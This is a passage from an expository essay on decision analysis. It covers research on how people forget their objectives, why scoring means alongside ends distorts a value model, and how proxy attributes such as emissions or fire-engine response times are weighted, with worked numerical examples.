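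It is easy to tick a plausible item on somebody else's list, so some of the recognized objectives may never have mattered much. As a partial check, Bond and colleagues' third study included an objective that nobody had mentioned, mentoring other employees, and the students rated it only 2.9. Because they had not ticked it, the low rating shows that they paid attention while rating but not that they had ticked carefully. The matching introduced an error in the other direction, because students were generous in deciding which of their own objectives matched those on the list. One student matched a good chance of a permanent job offer to finding out whether the field was suitable.

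The studies do not show whether the students had missed ends or only means, because Bond and colleagues deliberately did not separate the two. The internship list includes working for a respected company, enhancing one's résumé and becoming more attractive to employers. For many students these would form a chain, in which the company's name improves the résumé and the résumé attracts offers. A student who had written "get a good job after graduation" but forgotten the résumé would have missed only a means to an end already on her list, and the omission would not weaken her value model. But if she had forgotten an end, such as enjoying the summer, she could choose the wrong internship. Bond and colleagues think people overlooked both kinds of objective, but they do not say how many of each.

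So the 2008 studies test the wish list, not the tracing. As Bond and colleagues acknowledge, they also don't show that incomplete lists lead to worse decisions. Bond and colleagues cite a 1999 study in which León found that value-focused thinking gives people a more inclusive picture of a decision than thinking about alternatives does, but that too concerns how much people consider, not how well they sort it. To test the tracing, researchers could give two groups the same list, have only one group ask the four questions, and see whether that group found more ends and sorted the items more consistently.

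The 2008 paper also describes a real case that suggests which objectives people forget. The disk-drive maker Seagate had formed a new company, Seagate Software, from about a dozen firms it had bought. Keeney interviewed twelve of the new company's senior managers for about an hour each, asking about customers, shareholders, society and their personal hopes, then sent each a written list and a draft network to correct. The combined network had 39 objectives in eight groups. The managers agreed that it represented what the company wanted, but on average each had named only 14 of the 39, and just one had named more than half.

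Three of the eight groups contain what the company needed *from* its parent, its employees and its own units, such as resources and well-run operations. The other five contain what it hoped to achieve *for* its customers, employees, shareholders, parent and society. The first three groups are roughly means to the other five. On average, about five of the twelve executives named each objective in the "from" groups and about three named each one in the "for" groups, according to Bond and colleagues' table. Only one executive mentioned society. The division is imperfect, since "have significant profits" is in a "from" group, and the data come from a single company. But the executives seem to have named means more readily than ends, and asking "Why is that important?" ought to help most in such cases.

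Tracing could in principle recover many forgotten ends. Suppose a person has a 50% chance of listing a particular end, and the same chance of listing each of three means to it. If these chances are independent, the probability that she lists none of the four is (1/2)⁴, or about 6%. In the other 94% of cases, she has listed either the end itself or at least one means that she could trace to it. But if she tends to forget related objectives together, she will more often list none of the four and have nothing to trace.

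### Getting people to list more

In their 2010 paper, Bond and colleagues investigated why people forget objectives, and concluded that they think neither deeply nor broadly enough. They first asked students to list their objectives for buying a poster, then showed them how many they had missed and asked why. Of the 78 who gave usable answers, 49% said in one way or another that they had focused on too few aspects of the choice, and 36% that they hadn't thought hard enough.

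Bond and colleagues then went back to the 2008 data and divided each master list into four categories of similar objectives. In the first study, students had thought of an average of 2.60 objectives in their best category and 0.58 in their worst. If categories made no difference, Bond and colleagues would expect averages of 1.84 and 1.36. This looks like strong evidence that people forget objectives a whole category at a time.

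However, the comparison is flawed because Bond and colleagues ranked each student's categories after counting the objectives in them, and even a random scatter has a fullest and an emptiest category. Suppose each category contains three or four relevant objectives and a student has the same 44% chance, the study's average, of thinking of each one. Chance alone would then produce about 2.5 objectives in the fullest category and 0.6 in the emptiest, which is close to what they found. People may still forget whole branches at a time, but these figures are weak evidence of it.

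The paper's three experiments tested ways to help people list more objectives. In the first, 20 doctoral students listed an average of 7.25 objectives for choosing a dissertation topic. When they then saw headings such as "personal objectives after graduating", they added another 4.5, which they rated nearly as important as the originals. But the students also had a second chance to think, so the headings may not have caused the increase.

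In the second experiment, Bond and colleagues gave 158 new MBA students one chance to list their objectives in choosing a business school, using one of three sets of instructions. Students who saw headings from the start listed an average of 12.7 objectives, compared with 9.2 for those who had no help. Yet when shown the master list, students in both groups recognized an average of 7.9 relevant objectives that they had missed. The headings apparently led students to write more specific objectives without covering a wider range. A third group, which saw four sample objectives, missed an average of 10.8. The samples may have focused these students on objectives of the same kind. Psychologists have found a similar effect in memory, where seeing part of a list can make the rest harder to recall.

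In the third experiment, 295 MBA students listed an average of 6.39 objectives for choosing an internship and then received one of six requests to go back to their lists.

| Request | Objectives added |
|---|---|
| Review the list and add anything missing | 0.55 |
| The same, with a warning that people usually miss more than half | 2.77 |
| The warning, and a request for at least three more | 3.08 |
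| The warning, and a request for at least six more | 3.90 |
| The warning, and a request for at least nine more | 4.87 |
| The warning, and four headings | 3.56 |

A plain request to review the list had almost no effect, and only 20% of those students added anything. The warning accounted for most of the increase. Students who were asked for more objectives listed more, and they rated the additions about as important as their first ideas. These results support Keeney's advice to challenge people to double their lists. But the table shows only how many objectives people wrote, and the second experiment showed that people can write more without covering more. The table also doesn't show how many of the additions were ends.

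Bond and colleagues recommend that an analyst then ask of each objective, "Why is this objective important?", which they say often uncovers new fundamental objectives. This advice comes from people who have interviewed many clients, but they did not ask participants this question in their experiments.

### Regress, circles and convenient reasons

The question "Why is that important?" has no built-in rule for when to stop asking it. *Getting Started*, a list of questions for people facing a decision, asks whether they have said "why" often enough to reach their "bedrock wants and needs". Most chains of answers would eventually reach happiness or a good life, but the decision context ends them well before that. Stopping too early is probably the greater danger in practice. A manager who is tired, or who would find it awkward to say anything else, may say that following safety procedures just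 is important. The analyst can then ask whether following them would still matter if it had no effect on safety or anything else.

Sometimes the answers are circular. The pipeline company may want a good reputation to win permits, and want permits to complete projects that will improve its reputation. Both claims can be true if they concern different times. This year's reputation helps to win next year's permits, which lead to a better reputation the year after. Putting dates on the objectives turns the circle into a chain, but it does not explain why the managers want either one. If they value neither reputation nor permits for its own sake, both must serve another objective, such as revenue, that the managers have not yet identified.

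Tosunlu, Guillaume and Tsoukiàs (2023), in *Conflict Transformation and management. From Cognitive Maps to Value Trees*, use an algorithm to remove circles. Its input is a cognitive map, a diagram of what a person thinks influences what, for better or worse. The algorithm starts from a single fundamental value, which influences nothing else on the map, and works outwards, turning each influence into a relation between a means and an end. Where a thing has a negative influence on an end, its absence becomes the means. If a circle remains, the algorithm removes an arrow from the longest path. If several paths tie for longest, the client chooses, and in the remaining cases the algorithm removes an arrow arbitrarily. They prove that each map leads to only one result until the algorithm has to remove circles. After that there can be several, so two analysts who begin with the same map may disagree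 about which things are means to which ends.

To turn the result into a tree, they must also choose one path for any means that serves more than one end. They keep the shortest path to the fundamental value and drop longer ones as less relevant. In the pipeline network, this rule would keep the direct arrow from safety procedures to loss of life and delete the one from procedures to construction quality. The managers would no longer see that the procedures help prevent oil spills. A path's length is a poor guide to its importance, because it depends on how many intermediate steps the interviewer happened to ask about.

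People may also make up their reasons afterwards. Almost anyone can produce a respectable answer to "Why is that important?" A manager who favours the northern route because he doesn't want to move south may say that it protects the wetlands. It may do so, and every arrow in his network may be correct, but the objective that drives his choice is missing. Keeney recognizes in *Value-Focused Thinking* that people hide some objectives on purpose because discussing them publicly would do harm, and he recommends that they at least acknowledge them in private. The manager could ask himself whether he would be indifferent between the routes if a southern one did equally well on everything he had listed. If he would still prefer the north, his list is incomplete. The students who explained why they had forgotten their objectives for a poster may likewise have had no better access to the real cause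 than anybody else.

Tosunlu and colleagues also object that a network of means and ends may not reveal the whole structure of a person's values. They define objectives as actions required to reach a goal and values as standards that influence decisions, and they consider identifying objectives a different process from detecting values. The disagreement is partly about words, because Keeney defines an objective as a value expressed as a verb and an object, such as "minimize loss of life", which is not an action. But according to Tosunlu and colleagues, Keeney's values include priorities, trade-offs and attitudes to risk, and a diagram of what leads to what shows none of these.

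In the column on pipelines, Keeney asks whether it is worth $30 million to cut an offshore platform's annual chance of failure from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. Over thirty years, this would prevent about 0.03 failures, at a cost of roughly $1 billion per failure prevented. Two boards could agree on how maintenance affects accidents and how accidents affect deaths, spills and costs, and still give opposite answers.

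## Why scoring means alongside ends distorts a choice

Once a decision maker has traced her objectives back to their ends, she can build a value model. Keeney's rule is that the model includes only the fundamental objectives, which he says in *Developing Objectives and Attributes* (2007) should define why she is interested in the decision. Means objectives can still help experts forecast consequences. For example, a toxicologist needs to know how many tonnes of a pollutant a programme removes to estimate how many people it will keep healthy, but the value model scores only the health outcome.

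The rule follows from the definition of a means. Suppose a value model has a term for each of n ends and one more for a means m:

v = w₁v₁(e₁) + … + wₙvₙ(eₙ) + wₘvₘ(m)

If two alternatives have the same results on every end but differ on the means, the decision maker by definition doesn't care which she gets, so they should have the same score. Only the last term differs between them, so its weight wₘ has to be zero. This assumes her list of ends is complete. If it isn't, the means may be standing in for an end she has forgotten.

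### Counting emissions as well as illness

Suppose an agency can afford one of two clean-air programmes. It cares about illness and cost, and it would spend up to $100,000 to avoid one case of illness. Its value model therefore gives one point for each case avoided and subtracts 10 points for each million dollars spent. Programme A fits filters to a power station outside the city, and programme B replaces old buses in the crowded centre. A staff member suggests adding 0.2 points for each tonne of emissions cut, because people expect the agency to cut emissions.

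| Programme | Tonnes cut | Illnesses avoided | Cost | Score on illness and cost | Score with 0.2 points per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (power station) | 100 | 40 | $1 million | 30 | 50 |
| B (buses) | 10 | 60 | $2 million | 40 | 42 |

The extra term reverses the ranking, even though B would still avoid 20 more illnesses than A for another $1 million. That is $50,000 per illness avoided, half of what the agency is willing to pay. A much smaller weight would have had the same effect. B leads by 10 points on illness and cost, and A leads by 90 tonnes, so any weight above 10/90, or about 0.11 points per tonne, puts A ahead.

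The new model wrongly gives credit for emission cuts whether or not they protect anybody. Each tonne that A removes avoids 0.4 illnesses and each tonne that B removes avoids 6, but both earn the same 0.2 points. The model already credits A for all 40 illnesses it avoids, so the additional 20 points for its emission cuts reflect no further benefit.

A third programme shows the fault more clearly. For $1 million, it would cut 200 tonnes from a plant whose smoke blows out to sea, where nobody breathes it. Scored on illness and cost alone, this programme gets −10, which is worse than the 0 for doing nothing. The extra term raises its score to 30, so the agency would spend $1 million without preventing any illness.

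### When the means always delivers the end

The member of staff might answer that the term would be harmless if the agency considered only programmes for which emissions and illness fall together. But it would still change how the agency trades health against money. Let h be the number of illnesses avoided, t the tonnes cut and c the cost in millions of dollars, and suppose that h = r × t for every programme, with the same r. The original model is

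V = h − 10c

and the model with the extra term is

V′ = h + 0.2t − 10c = (1 + 0.2/r) × h − 10c

At A's rate of 0.4 illnesses per tonne, this comes to 1.5h − 10c. The agency now chooses as if it would pay $150,000 to avoid an illness, although nobody decided to raise the figure.

For example, suppose a larger set of filters cuts 130 tonnes, avoids 52 illnesses and costs $2.5 million. In the original model it scores 52 − 25 = 27, below A's 30. In the new one it scores 78 − 25 = 53, above A's 50. It avoids 12 more illnesses than A at an extra cost of $125,000 each, which is more than the agency meant to pay but less than the new model allows. As long as r is constant, two programmes change order only when the extra cost per illness avoided is between $100,000 and $150,000. If they cost the same, multiplying the health term by 1.5 cannot change their order.

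The agency could cancel the effect by giving illness a smaller weight k, chosen so that k + 0.2/r = 1. With r = 0.4, k is 0.5:

0.5h + 0.2t − 10c = 0.5h + 0.5h − 10c = h − 10c

Alternatively, the agency could leave the weight on illness at 1 and subtract 15 points per million dollars instead of 10, which would give the same ranking. Either correction requires the agency to know r and r to be the same for every programme, but r is different for the buses. With the reduced weight on illness, B scores 0.5 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 − 20 = 12, whereas its proper score is 40 and its score before the correction was 42. The correction therefore works only where the emissions term adds no information, and in that case the agency could leave the term out.

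A decision maker who sees both emissions and illness on the list might lower the weight on illness without being told to, but experiments suggest that she would not lower it enough. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, review five experiments on the "splitting bias". When analysts divided an objective in two and people weighted all the detailed objectives against one another, the two parts together received more weight than the undivided objective had. Some researchers found the bias even after telling people to avoid it. These experiments did not pair an end with a means, but an agency that lists both emissions and illness also gives health two places on the list, so a similar bias seems likely.

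Analysts can reduce this risk by having people weight broad headings first, such as health and cost, and then divide each heading's weight among the objectives under it. Most of the 61 environmental and energy applications that Marttunen and colleagues collected used this procedure, but it seems to have its own bias. Marttunen and colleagues compared the headings with the fewest and the most objectives in 103 sets of weights. In 71% of the sets, the average objective under the smallest heading received more weight than the average objective under the largest. People apparently don't give a heading much more weight because it contains more objectives. If emissions sat under "health", the total weight for health might hardly rise, but emissions would take some of the weight that belonged to illness, which is how B's score fell to 12.

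### Why a means rarely has a fixed worth

A weighted sum gives every unit of an attribute a fixed worth, whatever the levels of the other attributes. Two attributes are *preferentially independent* of the rest if the trade-off between them is the same at every level of the rest. Keeney's utility formulas for three or more attributes also require this. The commuter's preferences would meet this condition for time and money if she would pay the same extra dollar to save five minutes however far she had to walk from the station. If there are at least three attributes and every pair is preferentially independent of the rest, an additive formula can, under some technical conditions, correctly rank all consequences that involve no uncertainty.

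The decision analysts Smith and Dyer discuss this result in an exchange printed in *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022). Smith asks whether preferential independence among all the attributes is enough to justify an additive formula. Dyer agrees that it is, but has a reservation about cases where an analyst has defined each attribute's function separately. An additive formula can rank options correctly without measuring how strongly a person prefers one to another.

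Means tend to violate preferential independence because their benefits also depend on other causes. Suppose the agency drops illness from its model and instead scores tonnes cut, cost, and the number of people who breathe the affected air. About 20,000 people live near the power station, and 300,000 spend their days in the city centre. If each tonne cut avoids 0.02 illnesses per thousand people exposed, A avoids 40 illnesses and B avoids 60, as before. An illness avoided is worth $100,000 in either place, so a tonne is worth $40,000 near the power station and $600,000 in the centre. The trade-off between tonnes and dollars depends on the third attribute, the number of people exposed, so no single weight on tonnes can be right.

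When consequences are uncertain, a weighted sum requires a stronger condition, called *additive independence*. Attributes meet it if a person cares only about the probabilities of the results on each attribute separately, and not about which results occur together. The pipeline company from the previous section might score two safety features, a valve that shuts automatically and an outer wall around the pipe, either of which can contain a leak. In one design, there is a 50% chance that both work and a 50% chance that both fail. In another, exactly one works, and it is equally likely to be either. Each feature works half the time in both designs, so any weighted sum of "the valve works" and "the wall holds" gives the two designs the same expected score. But the first design spills oil in half of all leaks, and the second never does. If the managers score litres of oil spilled instead, the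 second design scores better.

However, tests of independence don't detect every means that is wrongly scored alongside ends. The formula h + 0.2t − 10c is a weighted sum, so somebody who always values a tonne at 0.2 points, wherever it comes from, passes both tests. To find the mistake, an analyst would have to ask that person what another tonne is worth if the number of illnesses stays the same.

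### Dependence as a warning

In *Analysis of Preference Dependencies Among Objectives*, Keeney (1981) advised analysts to first find out why preferences depend on one another when independence fails. They should then divide the attributes into components, or transform them into a different set with less dependence, so that a utility function is easier to build. In later work, he usually traced the dependence to a means objective listed among the fundamental ones or to a fundamental objective that had been left out.

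The agency can try both remedies on the clean-air programmes. It transforms its attributes if it replaces tonnes and people exposed with illnesses avoided, which also moves it from means to an end. It divides an attribute if it scores tonnes cut near the power station separately from tonnes cut in the centre, with 0.4 points for the former and 6 for the latter. A then scores 40 − 10 = 30 and B scores 60 − 20 = 40, which are the correct scores. But both kinds of tonne are still means, so an analyst can remove the dependence without reaching the ends. If 100,000 people moved out of the centre, the weight of 6 would be wrong, while the weight on an illness would not need to change.

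A missing end can also cause dependence. Suppose the agency scores illnesses in the north and south of the city separately, and its officials would pay more to avoid an illness in the north when the north already has more illness than the south. This is probably because they also care about how evenly the two halves of the city share the burden, not because avoiding illness in the north is a means to something else on their list. If they add evenness as an objective and score it separately, they can give every illness the same weight.

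Other cases fit neither diagnosis. Most people value an extra year of life less if they would spend it in severe pain, so the value of a longer life depends on its quality. Neither length nor quality is merely a means to the other, and it is hard to say what end is missing. An analyst could combine the two into years of healthy life, which is a transformation of the kind Keeney proposed in 1981, or use the multiplicative formula.

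She could also keep the dependence but confine it to one part of the model. Bacchus (2013), in *Graphical models for preference and utility*, studied preferences that are additively independent only when certain other attributes are held fixed. He showed that a network diagram can represent all such independencies exactly. In the diagram, two groups of attributes are independent given a third when every path between them passes through the third. For a medical decision, the diagram might connect length of life to quality of life and leave cost unconnected. The analyst would then need a joint function for length and quality of life but could add cost as a separate term.

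### Means in real value models

People often find it hard to say which objectives are means. Marttunen, Haag and colleagues list this among the drawbacks of means-ends networks in *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*, and describe several pressures that make lists of objectives grow. Ecologists and engineers already use many indicators and may want all of them included. Some stakeholders propose objectives that favour the alternative they prefer, and analysts may keep an objective they could justify removing out of respect for the person who suggested it.

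One of the cases Marttunen and colleagues studied is a plan for wastewater systems near Zurich, in which ten stakeholders compared 13 alternatives on 19 objectives. After the project ended, the researchers drew a means-ends network and found that three of the objectives could be means: good management, sufficient drainage capacity, and few structural failures in the drains. Each affects other objectives by several routes. For instance, when drains lack capacity, heavy rain can push untreated wastewater into streets and houses, where people may catch gastrointestinal infections. The model scores both drainage capacity and infections, so it may count some of the same harm twice.

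Deleting all three would be risky, though, because collapsed or blocked pipes can also damage property and disturb traffic and business. The list has no separate objective for property damage, so without "few structural failures" the model would leave out that harm. Marttunen and colleagues ask whether the suspected means cause double counting, whether they cover something the other objectives omit, and whether they serve as measurable substitutes for ends that are harder to assess. They don't answer these questions for the Swiss model, and no stakeholders took part in the later analysis.

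If alternatives that do well on one objective also do well on another, one objective may be a means to the other. In the Swiss data, drainage capacity, structural failures, infections from direct contact with wastewater and the space that equipment takes up on private land all had correlations of at least 0.9 with one another. But using less private space for equipment doesn't keep public sewers from collapsing. The planners had assembled the alternatives from packages of measures, and some packages did well or badly on several objectives at once. An analyst still needs a causal explanation before treating a correlation as evidence that one objective is a means to another.

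The distortion in the Swiss case may have been small. Marttunen and colleagues removed six objectives, including good management, and recalculated the results for all ten stakeholders. The best alternative changed for only one, whose first and second choices swapped places. But the researchers had chosen those six because they seemed to matter least, and had kept the other two suspected means objectives. One of these, drainage capacity, had a correlation of −0.9 with low cost, so any excess weight on it would favour expensive alternatives, much as the emissions term favoured the larger set of filters. The test doesn't measure the size of that effect.

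It is also unclear how common the problem is. The 61 applications that Marttunen, Belton and Lienert reviewed had 3 to 51 detailed objectives, with an average of 14.6. They did not sort these into means and ends, and for many it would have been difficult. Water quality, which appears in 21 of the applications, could be an end for a conservation group and a means for a health department. Small mistakes can add up in long lists. In three of the applications, the five to eight lowest-weighted objectives together counted for as much as the most important one. If several of those minor objectives were means to the same end, they could noticeably change that end's weight.

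A defender of Keeney's rule can reply that an analyst doesn't have to classify every objective correctly. She can take each objective she suspects is only a means, ask whether improving it would still matter if the other listed objectives stayed fixed, and remove it if it wouldn't. If it would still matter, she should identify why and score that instead. In the Swiss model, she might replace "few structural failures" with "minimize damage to property" and "minimize disruption to traffic and business", and leave infections to the objectives that already cover them. If engineers cannot forecast property damage, she could measure it by the number of pipe failures, as long as the weight reflects only the damage.

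An analyst can also check whether the classification matters. Keeney and Raiffa suggested asking the decision maker whether leaving out an objective could change the best course of action. Marttunen, Haag and colleagues believe that few analysts use this test, presumably because the question is hard to answer in one's head. But once the scores and weights are in a spreadsheet, the analyst can remove the objective and see how the ranking changes. If the same alternative still ranks first by a comfortable margin, there is no immediate need to settle whether the objective is a means.

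Removing the emissions term changes the winner between programmes A and B, so the agency has to decide whether to keep it. It could ask the staff member what good cutting the power station's emissions by 100 tonnes would do besides avoiding 40 illnesses. He might point out that the smoke damages crops on nearby farms. The agency would then have found a missing end, and it should estimate the crop damage under each programme rather than give both the same 0.2 points per tonne.

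## Using a measurable proxy in place of an end

An agency that scores programmes on illness or crop damage has to forecast these effects for each programme, and it may lack the data, time or money to do so. Analysts then often use a proxy that is easier to measure and tends to rise and fall with the end. The proxy replaces the end in the value model, so it causes no double counting, unlike the extra emissions term in the clean-air example. But the decision maker now has to judge what each level of the proxy is worth to her, and she can get that wrong even if she knows exactly what she wants.

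### Three kinds of attribute

A *natural attribute* follows directly from the objective. Baecher (1975), in *Comments on Decision Objectives and Attributes for the Nuclear Siting Study*, gives the amount of heat as the natural attribute for minimizing the waste heat that a plant releases into a river. Some objectives have more than one natural attribute. An analyst who wants to minimize health hazards could count deaths or estimate life expectancy, but Baecher credits Keeney with pointing out that the two scales are not equivalent. A hazard that kills ten people aged 20 takes away far more years of life than one that kills ten people aged 80, although the number of deaths is the same.

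A *constructed attribute* is a scale created for the purpose, usually because there is nothing obvious to count. Baecher calls it subjective. Keeney (1976), in *Preference Models of Environmental Impact*, reproduces one that Kalelkar and colleagues made to compare chemical spills from trains, lorries, ships and pipelines. It rises from "no effect" to a harmless residue, such as sugar or grain, then to lost leaves that grow back the next year, leaves that stay poisonous to animals, and finally sterilization of the whole environment. To put smells, bare trees and dead animals on a single scale, its designers had to make value judgements, for instance that poisonous leaves are worse than a year without leaves.

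A *proxy attribute* correlates with how far an objective is achieved but doesn't measure it directly. Baecher gives the example of using a pollutant's concentration to measure public health. Keeney describes a study of nuclear power sites on the New England coast in which Gros used four proxies, including the number of people living within fifteen miles and the temperature of the water released after cooling. Most people care about the water temperature only for its effect on marine life.

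The same attribute can be natural for one objective and a proxy for another. For example, tonnes emitted is a natural attribute for "minimize emissions" but a proxy for "minimize illness".

*Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (Keeney and Gregory, 2005) names five desirable properties of an attribute. The table explains each property and adds an example of a measure that lacks it.

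| Property | What it requires | A measure that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | People can tell from the level what the consequence is | "Moderate" harm to fish |
| Comprehensive | The scale covers everything the objective includes | Deaths, if the objective also includes injuries |
| Direct | The scale describes the end itself | Parts per million, as a measure of health |
| Operational | The analyst can get the data, and people can make trade-offs with it | Years of life lost to the fumes of one bus route |
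| Understandable | The people who must use the scale know what its levels mean | An entropy index of wildlife diversity, shown to a town council |

Baecher recommended trying the entropy index, which is higher when a site has more species and their numbers are more even. He also warned that a decision maker might find such measures meaningless.

Even an obvious measure can be inadequate. When Woodward-Clyde compared nuclear plant sites, one objective was to minimize harm to salmon and related fish. The number killed was not a comprehensive measure, because losing 1,000 fish from a stream of 1,000 is worse than losing 1,000 from a stream of 50,000, and the fish in each stream are genetically slightly different. The percentage killed was also inadequate, because it ignores how many fish there were. For streams with fewer than 100,000 fish, the analysts built a utility function over both stock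 size and the percentage killed. In larger streams, a plant could hardly kill half the fish, so the analysts used only the number killed.

Keeney and Gregory think that people give too little thought to choosing attributes, and offer a decision model for selecting among the three types. Baecher put a natural attribute first, then a proxy, and a subjective scale only if neither was available. There is a strong case for putting the natural attribute first, because it is direct by definition. The order of the other two is more doubtful. The kilograms of chemical spilled would be easier to record than a level on the constructed scale, but would not distinguish sugar from cyanide. A proxy may be the better choice if data are plentiful and its link to the end is well understood, but a rough scale that describes the damage itself may be more useful if that link varies greatly from case to case.

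### Minutes in place of lives

Fire departments want to save lives and property, but they usually measure how quickly their trucks arrive. In his 1975 survey, Keeney describes "how much is a minute of response time worth" as a classical question for them. He had published an answer in 1973 in *A Utility Function for the Response Times of Engines and Ladders to Fires*, which appeared in the journal *Urban Analysis*. New York's standard response to an alarm was three engines and two ladder trucks, so the function had five attributes, one response time for each vehicle. It represented the preferences of a deputy fire chief, and Keeney assessed it in connection with joint work by the city's fire department and the New York City-Rand Institute. With such a function, the department could compare operating policies by their overall effect on response times. Keeney and Raiffa (1993) also assess a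 five-attribute function for fire trucks in *Illustrative Applications*, a chapter of their book.

A fire chief who answers questions about response times has to think about burning buildings. How much it matters if the second engine is three minutes late depends on whether the first engine is already there, how fast fires spread and whether anybody is trapped. The final utility function contains his guesses about all this as well as his values, and nobody can separate the two by looking at it.

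In a 1975 article, the Rand researchers similarly presumed that a policy with shorter response times would also save lives and reduce damage, although they did not know by how much (quoted by Thomson, 2012, in the trade magazine *Fire Engineering*).

The proxy's great advantage was that analysts could forecast it. *A Model for Predicting Average Fire Engine Travel Times* gives a formula for the average travel time in a region:

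E(T) = α + β × [A / (n − λ × E(S))]^γ

A is the region's area, n the number of engines stationed there, λ the number of alarms per hour and E(S) the average number of engine-hours an alarm takes up. The product λ × E(S) is the average number of busy engines, and the fraction is the area each free engine covers. The remaining letters are constants estimated from data. Suppose a region of 10 square miles has 12 engines and gets six alarms an hour, each of which occupies one engine for half an hour. On average, three engines are busy and nine are free. A thirteenth engine would reduce the area per free engine from 1.11 square miles to 1. If γ is 0.5, the part of the travel time that depends on distance would fall by about 5%. New York changed the number and location of its engines partly because of this analysis.

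To forecast deaths, the analysts would have needed to know much more. The American standard for career fire departments, NFPA 1710, sets a target of four minutes' travel or less for an engine in 90% of incidents. According to slides by the Christian Regenhard Center (2019), the standard implies that equal responses produce equal outcomes, but the relationship is incomplete. Losses also depend on the type and condition of housing, on poverty, and on how many children and old people live in an area, so two districts with identical response times could have very different numbers of deaths.

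### What a level of the proxy is worth

If a decision maker knows her utility for the end and how likely each level of the end is at a given level of the proxy, she can calculate the correct utility of the proxy. Let x be the end, such as the number of illnesses, and y the proxy, such as tonnes emitted. The utility of y is the expected utility of x given y:

u*(y) = E[u(x) | y] = Σ P(x | y) × u(x)

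Suppose scientists don't know how harmful a pollutant is. Each tonne causes either 0.2 or 0.8 illnesses, with equal probability, and whichever rate is correct applies to every tonne. Suppose also that the agency's *disutility*, the negative of its utility, is the square of the number of illnesses. It then minds each additional illness more than the one before, perhaps because the local clinic fills up. The correct disutility of y tonnes is

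0.5 × (0.2y)² + 0.5 × (0.8y)² = 0.02y² + 0.32y² = 0.34y²

It is tempting to use the average rate of 0.5 illnesses per tonne instead. That gives

(0.5y)² = 0.25y²

which is too low by about a quarter. For 10 tonnes, the correct figure is 34, the average of 4 (two illnesses, squared) and 64 (eight illnesses, squared). The shortcut gives 25, the disutility of exactly five illnesses. The missing 0.09 in the coefficient is the variance of the rate, because the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance.

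Using the average rate can change the choice. Suppose the agency could instead license a plant whose 10 tonnes of a better-understood pollutant would certainly cause 5.5 illnesses. Its disutility is 5.5² = 30.25, which is lower than the first plant's expected disutility of 34 but higher than the 25 calculated from the average rate. An agency that used the average rate would therefore wrongly choose the first plant.

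The agency can safely use averages if its disutility is proportional to the number of illnesses, but many people's preferences are not proportional in this way. Keeney compares an option that kills half the fish in a stream with one that has an even chance of killing all or none. The average loss is the same, but he expects most people to prefer the certain loss of half.

How well the average works as an approximation also depends on why the number of illnesses is uncertain. If each tonne had its own independent chance of causing 0.2 or 0.8 illnesses, the high and low values would mostly cancel out. The expected disutility of 10 tonnes would be 25.9, and the average would be a good approximation. It is a poor one when the uncertainty comes from ignorance about the pollutant, because every tonne will then have the same illness rate, whether high or low.

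Baecher found the same fault in a measure of radiation burden that Avenhaus, Häfele and McGrath had proposed for siting nuclear facilities. They added the dose from a plant's continual releases, r, to the average dose from accidents, E[c]. In general, as Baecher notes,

E[u(r + c)] ≠ u(r + E[c])

Suppose a plant gives its neighbours 10 units of radiation a year and has a 1% chance of an accident that would give them another 1,000. The average dose from accidents is 10, so the total burden is 20. If disutility is the square of the dose, this burden has a disutility of 400, but the correct expected disutility is 0.99 × 10² + 0.01 × 1,010² = 10,300. Baecher objected even to adding the doses together before assessing utilities, because slow and sudden releases affect illness and death differently.

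Average response times can also mislead. Thomson calculates that New York's average response to serious fires between 2002 and 2010 was four minutes and one second. About 46% of responses took more than four minutes, and the longest took over 45 minutes. If each minute of a fire does more harm than the last, one two-minute and one eight-minute response are worse than two five-minute responses, even though the average is the same. But another minute may matter less after a room has burned out, so the two five-minute responses could be worse.

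### How people weight a proxy

Few decision makers calculate on paper how much weight a proxy should get. Keeney and Raiffa argued that assessing utilities over a proxy requires inferences that may be too complex for people to make consistently. Fischer, Damodaran and colleagues tested this in a pollution control experiment, reported in *Preferences for Proxy Attributes* (1987). Each participant assessed two utility functions, one over the cost of control and the number of pollution-related illnesses, and the other over cost and the level of emissions, an indirect measure of illness. Expected utility theory prescribes how much weight a participant should give emissions, based on the relation between emissions and illness and the participant's answers about illness.

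Almost all participants gave emissions more weight than that. The excess was large, and it led to a substantial loss of expected utility in a simulated policy decision.

Fischer and colleagues compared three explanations. Under the *best guess* model, people replace the uncertain consequence with a single estimate. Under the *worst case* model, they assume the most harmful consequence. Under the *relative importance* model, they rely on a general sense of how important each objective is, without estimating the consequences of the proxy.

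The pollutant with the uncertain rate shows how the three differ. Suppose an official has considered outcomes from 0 to 10 illnesses and would pay $20 million to reduce illnesses from 10 to 0. Ten illnesses have a disutility of 100, so each point is worth $200,000 to her. How much should she pay to eliminate 10 tonnes of emissions?

| Rule | Disutility of 10 tonnes | What she would pay |
|---|---|---|
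| Expected utility | 34 | $6.8 million |
| Best guess (0.5 illnesses per tonne) | 25 | $5 million |
| Worst case (0.8 illnesses per tonne) | 64 | $12.8 million |
| Relative importance | 100 | $20 million |

In the last row, she feels that health matters more than money and gives the full range of emissions the same weight she gave the full range of illness, without asking how much illness 10 tonnes would cause. The best-guess rule makes her pay too little in this example, so it could not explain the participants' bias, but either of the other rules could. Fischer and colleagues' results strongly favoured relative importance. The Woodward-Clyde committee made a related mistake when it weighted a dozen attributes without considering their ranges.

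Some participants may also have minded emissions for damaging trees or spoiling the view. If so, they had good reason to give emissions more weight than illness alone would justify, and the result overstates the bias. But this would not explain why a general sense of importance predicted the weights better than the other two models did.

One remedy is to ask people about their ends and use a model to calculate how much they value the attributes that serve as proxies. Butler, Dyer and Jia examined this approach in *Using Attributes to Predict Objectives in Preference Models* (2006), for cases where a person receives a ready-made list of attributes, as a car buyer does from a brochure. In their two-step method, the person first judges how the attributes affect each of her objectives and then weights the objectives. These judgments determine the weights on the attributes. For instance, suppose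 a buyer cares equally about safety and running costs, and judges that another 100 kg makes a car 4 points safer but 6 points worse on running costs. The implied value of the extra 100 kg is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6 = −1. If she were asked directly how much she values a heavier car, she would have to do this calculation in her head.

In their simulations, the two-step method produced less error than weighting the attributes directly, except when there were only a few attributes and objectives. With six attributes and three objectives, direct weighting takes six judgements, but each one combines effects on three objectives. The two-step method takes 18 judgements about effects and three about importance, all of them simpler. With two attributes and one objective, there is little to combine, so the extra judgements help less. Simulations do not measure how large people's errors are in each kind of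 judgement, so it remains uncertain when the two-step method becomes worthwhile.

### Preferences that change with knowledge

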